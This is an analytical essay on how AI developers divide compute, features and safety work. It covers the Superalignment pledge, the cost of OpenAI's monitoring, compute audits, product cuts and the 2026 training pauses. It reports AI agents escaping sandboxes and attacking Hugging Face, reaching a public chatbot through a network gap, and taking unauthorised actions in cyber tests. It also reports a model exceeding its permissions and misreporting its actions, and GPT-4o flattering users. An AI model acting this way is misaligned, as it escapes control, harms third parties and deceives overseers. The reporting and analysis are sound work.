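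OpenAI also had not said when it would provide the compute. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had until July 2027, especially since the research plan needed the most compute only once the automated researcher existed. That argument is hard to reconcile with Murati's reported remark, or with OpenAI refusing chips to the people who were supposed to build the automated researcher.

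The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity equalled about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If the end-2023 figure is close to what OpenAI meant by "secured", 20% was about 20,600 chips. OpenAI could then have kept its promise in full while giving this research only 5.3% of its capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.2% at the end of 2025.

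Growth doesn't explain the shortfall in the team's first year, though. Even 2% of the much larger capacity at the end of 2024, seven months after OpenAI disbanded the team, would have been less than 8% of the end-2023 figure. The quarterly budget is a better explanation. Safety work with a four-year deadline had to compete every three months with work that was needed sooner, and the published pledge set no minimum for any quarter.

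### Monitoring as a condition of running the model

In August 2026, while some of its training was on hold, OpenAI described a monitoring system that gets its compute differently. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or chunk of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

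OpenAI estimated that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads. The added compute is a safety overhead, meaning the extra time, compute or lost performance that results from a safety measure. OpenAI required the monitors for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model was at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a more powerful model, it required them for all tool use.

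Staff can't run the covered work without the monitors, so monitoring doesn't depend on spare chips. Its compute also grows automatically with use of the model, whereas the Superalignment pledge was tied to 2023 capacity.

But monitoring differs from alignment research. It can catch a model misbehaving without showing anyone how to build one that behaves well, and a developer could fully fund it while underfunding alignment research. OpenAI won't bill customers for its monitors, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026), so it also has a reason to make them cheaper. That would be welcome if the cheaper monitors caught just as much misbehavior.

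### What a 20% overhead costs

Let f be the share of a developer's useful work that it monitors. For each unit of useful work, the monitors use another 0.2 × f units of compute. With a fixed supply of chips, output falls to

1 / (1 + 0.2 × f)

of what it would have been without monitoring. If everything is monitored, output falls to 83%, and the monitors use a sixth of all the chips.

Better algorithms can make up for this. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so each year a developer needs only a sixth as much compute for the same result. At that rate, the time needed to gain back a factor of 1.2 is

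365 × ln(1.2) / ln(6) ≈ 37 days

The last column below shows how the answer changes if algorithms improve only threefold a year.

| Share of work monitored | Output | Delay, at sixfold a year | Delay, at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 37 days | 61 days |
| 50% | 91% | 19 days | 32 days |
| 25% | 95% | 10 days | 16 days |

Full coverage is an upper limit for a system like OpenAI's. Pretraining uses a great deal of compute, but the model produces no answers during it, so these monitors have nothing to read.

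The 37 days are a one-off delay, so a developer that keeps the overhead at 20% stays 37 days behind where it would have been. This assumes that monitoring doesn't slow the discovery of better algorithms, which is doubtful because researchers need compute for their experiments. In the worst case, research slows in proportion to compute and the developer loses a further 61 days every year. The further loss is probably between zero and 61 days a year, since discoveries also depend on people and ideas.

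For a company three months ahead of its rivals, 37 days is about 40% of the lead. The company keeps its full lead if its rivals have the same overhead.

Overheads can also fall quickly. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described filters that check requests and answers for dangerous content, mainly help with weapons. The filters increased inference compute by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's next version, published in January 2026, added about 1% to inference compute. If these overheads applied to all of a developer's compute, the first would delay progress by 43 days at the sixfold rate, and the second by about two.

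Most of the saving comes from checking in stages, as OpenAI's monitors also do. For example, a filter that uses 25% as much compute as the model adds 25% if it checks everything. If a much simpler detector that uses 1% checks everything first and passes on the most suspicious 2%, the total added compute is 1% + 2% × 25%, or 1.5%. However, the full filter never checks anything the simple detector misses.

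### Reserving a third of the budget

This kind of overhead comes from running safeguards on existing models. Safety research needs its own budget. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use.

Giving safety work a third of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 would have taken about $1.7 billion, more than three times what the company spent on its final training runs. OpenAI could have left those runs alone by cutting its other R&D compute from about $4.5 billion to $2.8 billion. It would then have had far fewer chips for testing ideas, so later models would probably have come more slowly.

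Safety teams might also struggle to use so much compute well. The 20,600 chips in the estimate above would have given each of the 25 people on the Superalignment team more than 800. Gan's race model assumes steeply diminishing returns to safety compute. If AI agents end up doing much of the research, a small team could use far more compute.

The case for a reserve holds even if a third isn't exactly the right share. A reserve set as a share of current compute would have grown about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, along with OpenAI's capacity. The Superalignment team also wouldn't have had to argue for its compute again every quarter. A smaller share that a team can count on may be more useful than a larger one that depends on who leads the team. The reserve should be a share of compute rather than money, because a company could meet a spending target by hiring researchers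 without giving them enough chips.

### Why a percentage is hard to audit

An auditor would first need to know the developer's total compute. Developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they use, so outsiders estimate capacity from electricity and spending, as Epoch AI explains in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Its 90% range for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100 equivalents. An allocation of 250,000 H100 equivalents would be 20% of the low figure but only 11% of the high one.

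A developer's own auditor could see the real total but would still have to choose whether to measure chips, computing power or spending. If a company has 50 old chips and 50 new ones that are three times as fast, and it gives its safety team 20 old chips, the team has 20% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power. Measuring by spending gives a third figure. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time than final training runs do, so a dollar spent on experiments may buy fewer calculations.

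The hardest problem is deciding what counts as safety work. Training a coding agent to report its mistakes, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes counting any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This stops a company from relabelling its product research as safety work, but it would also exclude a good deal of real safety work. A developer could honestly report very different shares of compute used for safety, depending on the definition.

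Dean and Larsen want developers to log every workload in chip-hours, along with who ran it and which model, code and data it used. AI and human reviewers would sort the workloads, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the result. The records are meant to verify that a company has slowed its capabilities research, but they would also show whether a safety team got its share of compute.

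They concede that this basic version isn't robust enough against a company determined to cheat. With further measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. That would be enough to catch a large shift, such as capabilities research falling from 66% of compute to 20% in their invented example. In the same example, R&D that doesn't improve capabilities gets only 4%. If the error is 6% of total compute, auditors couldn't reliably tell whether that research had doubled or disappeared.

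### Changing the price of compute

A government that can't check how developers divide their chips might try to influence what the chips cost. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled what this would do to safety. In their race model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α / performance^θ

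A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its "safety" is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so a safety of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive compute is when used for safety and for performance, respectively, while α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with more compute. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable.

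If the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes the outcome safer when θ is greater than α/β and less safe when θ is less than α/β. If a lower price leads a developer to double its compute for both safety and performance, safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θ × β). With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 2, safety falls from 9 to about 6.4, and the chance of avoiding disaster drops from 90% to 86%, because the extra performance creates problems faster than the extra safety compute solves them. With θ at 0.5, the chance rises to about 91%.

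The effect of a tax or subsidy depends on θ, and nobody has a good measurement of θ for frontier models. Anthropic's more compute-efficient classifiers suggest that safety compute is becoming more productive (a higher A), but they don't show whether each new generation of models is harder to make safe.

Jensen and colleagues also looked at subsidies for a single developer. A big enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner can concentrate on safety. A modest subsidy can make disaster more likely. This often happens when the developer that worries more about disasters gets cheap chips, because its less worried rival cuts back on safety to keep up. If the less worried developer gets the subsidy, it has less need to cut back on safety, and the more worried developer won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up.

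These results come from solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, so they are patterns that have not been proven to hold in general. The result about very large subsidies also assumes that developers want performance only to win. A developer that wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake might spend its cheap chips on performance even with no rival close behind.

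## When developers cut features or ship less reliable products

A developer that runs short of time or chips can take them from safety work. It can also sell less, or sell something that works less well, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done since 2025. Customers complained and the companies explained what happened, so outsiders can often judge whether the cause was a deadline, a shortage of compute or an ordinary mistake.

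### Fixing the date and cutting features

Many software teams prepare for overruns by fixing the release date and letting the features vary. In DSDM, a project method from the 1990s, a team sorts features into those the release must have, should have, could have and won't have this time. The must-haves should take no more than about 60% of the planned effort. If everything takes one and a half times as long as expected, the must-haves fill 90% of the schedule, and the team still releases on time but without most of the other features.

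Cutting features works well when they are separate pieces of code. A team can remove an unfinished calendar from an app without touching the address book. A model's skills aren't separate in this way, because training adjusts the same billions of numbers to improve coding, translation and chemistry together. A developer that falls behind therefore can't drop translation to finish a coding model sooner. It can stop training early, but that is likely to make the model a little worse at many things. Removing a skill afterwards usually takes more training and more tests.

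Developers have more freedom with everything around the model. They can hold back a voice mode, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, limit how much each customer uses the model, or shut down another product that runs on the same chips.

### Too many customers for Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 for a handful of business customers, to give itself time to add computing capacity. By 10 September the model was open to paying users and the company was still short of capacity, so it stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan, as Osmonbekov reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (2026). Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of product, said this plan put the most strain on its systems, and that the company wanted to take "the smallest step" that would keep access as broad as possible. Existing subscribers kept their accounts.

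The choice of plan made commercial sense. The $200 plan allowed 20 times as much use as the Plus plan. If Plus still costs $20 a month, as it did in 2023, and everyone uses their full allowance, 20 Plus subscribers would use as much compute as one $200 subscriber but would pay $400 in total.

OpenAI resumed sales of its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan on 30 September with about half the earlier usage allowance, measured at its per-request prices for programmers. According to *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* (Keverenge, 2026), OpenAI said that cheaper models and the removal of a five-hour usage cap should make up for the cut. A subscriber can do as much as before if the cost of a typical task has halved, but only two thirds as much if it has fallen by a quarter. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* confirms that the price stayed the same and lists a new $500 plan, which includes a faster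 version of Astra.

A compute shortage caused this cut in features. OpenAI had halted sign-ups for the same reason in November 2023. By its own figures, its computing capacity then grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, but demand evidently grew too. The launch date probably contributed, since OpenAI opened the model to the public before it had enough chips to serve everyone willing to pay. OpenAI had also paused some training runs by then, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, treats that as a separate safety decision.

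### The "code red" at OpenAI

Developers can also delay some products to free staff for others. On 1 December 2025, Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was in a "code red". Google had released Gemini 3 Pro the month before, and it beat ChatGPT on several benchmarks. According to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025), Altman wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user. To free staff for this work, OpenAI delayed advertising, shopping agents and Pulse, a version of the assistant that offers help without being asked. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI also paused work on its video app, Sora.

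OpenAI therefore reduced the scope of its work across the company, partly to make ChatGPT more reliable. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said a code red was a way to "define things that can be deprioritized". Delaying advertising held back revenue, but it also helped protect ChatGPT, because ads might have pushed users towards other chatbots.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo and less than a month after the model's predecessor. Simo denied that the code red explained the timing. She said that the company had been building the model "for many months", though she accepted that the code red had helped with the release (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Executives added that business customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so a working version existed before the memo.

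Developers can choose a launch date with rivals in mind even when a model is nearly finished. Sun (2025) cites a report by The Verge that OpenAI's planned dates often shift because of development problems, limited server capacity or competitors' announcements. Neither account establishes whether anyone shortened the tests on GPT-5.2. The published lists of postponed projects don't include safety work, but they cover products, and a postponed safety experiment has no missed launch for reporters to notice.

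### Closing Sora

Sora resumed after the pause, but OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026. The app had launched in September 2025 and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January downloads had fallen 45%. OpenAI announced in March that it would close Sora, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists 24 September as the closing date for the Sora API.

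OpenAI said it shut down Sora because demand for compute was growing and it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs, according to CNN (2026). Altman said OpenAI needed "to concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies, as quoted in Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*. The Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI's search for chips for its coding and business products mattered more than Sora's bills or copyright problems, according to Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down*.

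The Journal reported that Sora cost around $1 million a day and had about 500,000 users, down from a million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. That is $2 per user per day, or about $60 a month. If the whole cost was for chips at $2.25 an hour, the price used earlier for OpenAI's research compute, Sora used about 18,500 chips. That is only around 1% of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, but nearly as many as the 20,600 chips the Superalignment pledge may have covered. OpenAI moved Sora's compute to coding, business products and agents.

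OpenAI also lost Disney as a partner by closing the app. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the deal collapsed before any money changed hands.

OpenAI closed Sora to free compute, but Sora was expensive and losing users, so OpenAI might have closed it even with compute to spare. A better test would be a developer giving up a popular, profitable feature to finish its safety work on time.

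At the meeting where OpenAI employees learned about Sora, Altman also handed off oversight of safety and security so that he could concentrate on raising money and securing data centres. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, took over safety, and Greg Brockman, the president, took over security. Chen may have more time for safety than Altman did, but he also runs the research that safety work sometimes slows down.

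### Products that weren't good enough

Sometimes a developer has enough chips but still can't release what it planned because the product doesn't work well enough. In June 2024 Apple announced a version of its assistant Siri that would draw on a user's messages and files and carry out tasks across apps. It released that year's iPhone software in September, on its usual schedule, without these features. In March 2025 Apple said the features would take longer than it had thought. Craig Federighi, its head of software, later said the company had a working version that wasn't reliable enough.

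Apple kept its annual release date and cut features to protect reliability, much as a DSDM team would. The features were easy to cut because the rest of the phone's software worked without them. Cutting them embarrassed Apple mainly because it had already advertised them.

A company whose product is the model itself has less to cut, because it can't ship only the part of a model that works. Meta announced its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, in April 2025. The next month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta had already released two smaller Llama 4 models, so it had something to offer in the meantime.

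A company that will delay a launch for months to get better test scores could also delay it two weeks for a safety evaluation. But it has a stronger commercial reason to wait for better scores, because reviewers will compare a weak model with its rivals on launch day.

### A ChatGPT update that flattered users

OpenAI rolled out an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour OpenAI calls sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

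OpenAI gave an unusually full account of the decisions behind the release in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked useful on their own. One rewarded the model in training for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

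The automated tests before launch generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and staff were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy.

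OpenAI trusted the good scores over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It gave too much weight to the qualities it could measure, a problem similar to the one Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask theory describes for pay. OpenAI also admitted that it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, not to block a launch. It promised that in future it would treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a release, even without a precise measurement.

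Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that the missing tests indicate a premature release. That is a fair description, but it doesn't show that a deadline was to blame. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a date, and the company had no public deadline because it expected the changes to be subtle and hadn't announced the update beforehand. Delaying the release by a week or two to write a sycophancy test would probably have done the company little harm. However, this account is OpenAI's own, and a company has little reason to volunteer that it was in a hurry.

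The update was a safety problem as well as a reliability problem, because encouraging a person in a mental health crisis to act on an impulse could do serious harm. OpenAI acknowledged safety concerns of this kind.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026 many programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become careless. A widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chipmaker AMD, found that the agent was reading less before it changed code, making more mistakes and needing more help. Users and competitors suspected that Anthropic was making the model worse to save compute.

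It was reasonable to suspect that Anthropic was degrading its models because it was short of compute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by April. The company had announced fewer big data-centre deals than some rivals, suffered several outages and tightened its usage limits at peak hours. OpenAI's revenue chief wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic had made a mistake by not securing enough compute, though OpenAI is a competitor and not a neutral source. Anthropic said that it does not degrade its models to cope with demand.

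The company traced the complaints to three changes, which it described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

- On 4 March it lowered the default "effort", which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. On high, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Medium did slightly worse in Anthropic's tests but was much faster on most tasks. Users said they preferred better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
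- On 26 March it tried to make it cheaper and quicker to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour, by clearing the model's old reasoning once. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model to keep its text between actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. This change passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

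Anthropic deliberately lowered the effort setting, trading quality for speed. The lost reasoning came from a programming mistake that got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test. Only the length limit may be linked to a deadline, because Anthropic shipped it alongside a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. But Anthropic tested the limit for weeks, which doesn't suggest a last-minute rush.

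All three changes were meant to make the model faster, cheaper to run or less wordy. A model that thinks less uses less compute whatever the motive, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the effect. Anthropic said the changes didn't affect its API, where customers pay by usage. That fits its explanation, but it also fits the accusation, because a company short of compute would have more reason to economise on subscribers who pay a flat fee.

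If limited compute contributed to these problems, it more plausibly did so indirectly than through a secret policy of making the model worse. A company that has to serve fast-growing demand will probably make more changes like these, and each one could break something.

### Bugs and outages

Some failures have no visible link to a deadline or a chip shortage. Between August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse. Some requests went to the wrong servers, and some answers contained odd characters or broken code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. In the worst hour, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (InfoQ, 2025). A separate fault had affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours, as Willison noted in *Anthropic status* (2025).

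Anthropic said that heavy demand caused none of the three bugs and that it never lowers quality because of server load. It admitted that its staff took too long to notice them. Users pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three kinds of hardware. Using several kinds of chip lets a developer obtain more compute but creates more ways for the service to go wrong, so the search for compute may still have contributed slightly to the bugs.

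Outages can also result from ordinary mistakes. On 14 December 2025 an error in network settings disrupted several Claude models for 78 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025). If every request failed during that time and nothing else went wrong all month, the service was up for 99.83% of December. An uptime figure is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer is short of chips, because a single wrong setting can lower it as much as a surge in demand.

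### How long the problems lasted

Users noticed most of these problems within days, and the companies could undo them.

| Problem | Lasted | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude outage, December 2025 | 78 minutes | Mistake in network settings |
| Limit on length in Claude Code, April 2026 | 4 days | Tests too narrow, possibly a launch date |
| Flattery by ChatGPT, April 2025 | 5 days | Misjudged test results |
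| Lost reasoning in Claude Code, spring 2026 | 15 days | Bug in a cost-saving feature |
| No new $200 ChatGPT subscriptions, September 2026 | 20 days | Too little compute |
| Worst-affected Claude Sonnet 4 requests, summer 2025 | 30 days | Infrastructure bug |
| Lower effort in Claude Code, spring 2026 | 34 days | Deliberate choice of speed over quality |

None of the seven can clearly be blamed on a launch date. But most of the explanations come from the companies, which would find it easier to admit to a bug than to a rushed launch.

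The developers could make these repairs because the models run on their own servers. OpenAI still had the earlier version of GPT-4o. Two days after the rollout, it saw that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions that night. The next morning it began switching everyone back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Anthropic restored the old effort setting with an ordinary update. It also reset every subscriber's usage limits, which made up for some of the inconvenience.

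A developer can usually repair a product faster than it can replace a missing safety test. When it skips a test, users have nothing to complain about, and the old version it could return to may have the same dangerous ability. Some effects of product decisions can't be reversed, though. OpenAI can't undo a decision that someone made because ChatGPT encouraged it, Sora's team has moved on to robotics research, and the Disney deal is gone.

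Reliability problems can stay hidden if they affect only some requests. Suppose users normally complain about 2% of answers, and a bug doubles that rate to 4% for one answer in 20. The overall complaint rate rises only to 2.1%. A company with millions of users could measure that difference, but it might easily attribute it to a busy week or new customers. When Anthropic began investigating reports of problems with Claude Code in early March, it couldn't at first distinguish them from normal variation, and neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems.

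### Counting only the cuts that people see

There are many more public examples of slow, missing or faulty AI products than of shortened safety tests, but this doesn't mean developers cut features and reliability more often. Millions of people use the products and post about them, while a shortened test becomes public only if an insider talks or the developer discloses it.

Suppose that in one year developers make 10 cuts to features or reliability and 10 cuts to safety testing. If the public learns about nine in ten of the product cuts and one in ten of the testing cuts, it counts nine product cuts and one testing cut. If there were 40 testing cuts instead, the public would count only four and would still conclude that developers cut products more often than testing. Correcting the count would require knowing how many testing cuts stay secret, which nobody outside the companies knows.

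Some scope cuts are just as hard to see. People noticed the missing Siri features because Apple had announced them, and reporters learned what the code red had delayed because somebody leaked a memo. If a developer drops a feature before announcing it, customers don't know anything is missing. A team that gave up such a feature to keep three weeks of safety testing would be doing what safety advocates want, but outsiders would probably never hear about it.

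## When safety concerns delay training or release

A developer that is running late can also delay the release and keep all its features and tests. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 it announced the model but released only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI later spent months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for more safety testing and partly to avoid starting a race among AI developers. That race began anyway after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

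In these cases the developer had already trained the model and delayed only its release. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also interrupted or postponed training.

### Limited access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic held back its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. While it finished its safety measures, it gave early, controlled access to people who defend computer systems, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic Delays Mythos Preview, Offers Early Access to Defenders* (2026).

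This decision affected who got the model at least as much as when they got it. Selected defenders had it in April, and everyone else waited until June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with conservative filters. In a critical timeline, The Next Web wrote that Anthropic had withheld its most powerful model, called for an industry slowdown and then "released that model anyway". The dates also fit a kinder reading, that the company used the two months to build filters that made a public release safe enough.

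### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's first pause

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI reported problems with a model it had trained to work on long tasks. Staff who used the model internally saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access and used the failures to design new tests.

OpenAI published that account on 20 July. The same day, it discovered that AI agents it was testing were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Thousands of agents had escaped their sandbox, a test environment normally cut off from the internet, and hundreds had joined the attack, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the agents' safeguards for the tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down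 its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

OpenAI described its response on 18 August. It had immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then checked each workload before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release while it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring.

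OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI said Astra played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

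The two-week pause began in late July, soon after the breach and before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, so the breach is the more likely trigger. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026), which may be true of the programme as a whole. Fortune called the pause the first time OpenAI had halted any development over safety.

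OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra for its first customers on 3 September, 27 days after the warning about its cyber abilities. Without the original launch date, outsiders can't tell how much of that time was a delay.

When the two-week pause ended, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it looked for evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave as intended. Many Astra workloads also still had to be moved to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

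### Anthropic's summer pauses

Anthropic at first presented itself as not needing a pause, saying its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September the company disclosed that it too had paused some work.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July in which its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' normal cyber safeguards for these tests, and in one case a mistake in an outside group's test environment gave a model access to the internet. Afterwards Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By September it had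 resumed most of this training, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

Anthropic had argued that more capable models gave it no immediate reason to stop. These pauses followed accidents, so they don't flatly contradict that position, but few people who read it in August would have guessed that Anthropic had stopped some of its own training.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and assigned pretraining researchers to security and safeguard work. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its usual work. This is one of the clearest cases of a developer giving up feature development for safety work, although some of the engineers worked on reliability instead.

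A pause can also delay safety work. Anthropic's outside evaluators couldn't run their cyber tests during the pause, and OpenAI's next pause stopped evaluations along with training.

### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was training on a task that involved searching a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, in which the company said its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

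Once that assumption failed, part of the argument for continuing no longer held. OpenAI stopped the training run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again to look for other gaps.

OpenAI later said the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Most of the work stopped for less than those 11 days, because OpenAI at first halted only the run in which the agent had escaped.

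The second escape casts doubt on how well the first pause worked because, as Kahn noted, it suggested that the improvements OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough. OpenAI may not have found every problem this time either. The research firm Transluce said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to Kahn's questions about this.

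### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) calls this combination potentially dangerous. A person supervising such an agent might not find out that it had exceeded its authority.

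Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. A model that works more independently also has more chances to do things nobody asked for, so the improvement made the failed tests more serious.

The Wall Street Journal described OpenAI's decision to pull GPT-6.1 Astra as a cancellation, while the Associated Press called it a delay. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, also expected a delay. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra, a better model, in November. Customers therefore waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned.

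Two things made it easier for OpenAI to hold the model back. It had other new models to sell, since GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old and Sol and Luna had just been added. It also hadn't publicly promised the October launch, which most people apparently learned of from the report that it was off. Apple, by contrast, had publicly promised the Siri features it delayed.

The launch date had limited testing for GPT-4o, but this time OpenAI stopped the launch because of the test results. In doing so, it kept the promise it made after the sycophancy episode to block releases over such behaviour.

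### Anthropic postpones a pretraining run

On 30 November Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", in the words of the essay that StanislavKrym quotes. Anthropic had decided that its security and alignment were not yet good enough for its next generation of models. It wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. According to Lotz, he said Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

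The six-week delay applies only to pretraining. In the meantime, Anthropic can still refine and sell its existing models and use them in research. Some reports confuse this delay with two other decisions. Anthropic has paused model launches for safety reasons, which affects when customers get a finished model. It also plans to experiment with waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make later models more capable.

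The table lists the main delays of 2026.

| When | What the developer delayed | For how long | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | About two months, until Fable 5 | Unfinished safety measures |
| Summer | Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions in tests |
| July to August | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's next models for release | Two weeks | Security and monitoring |
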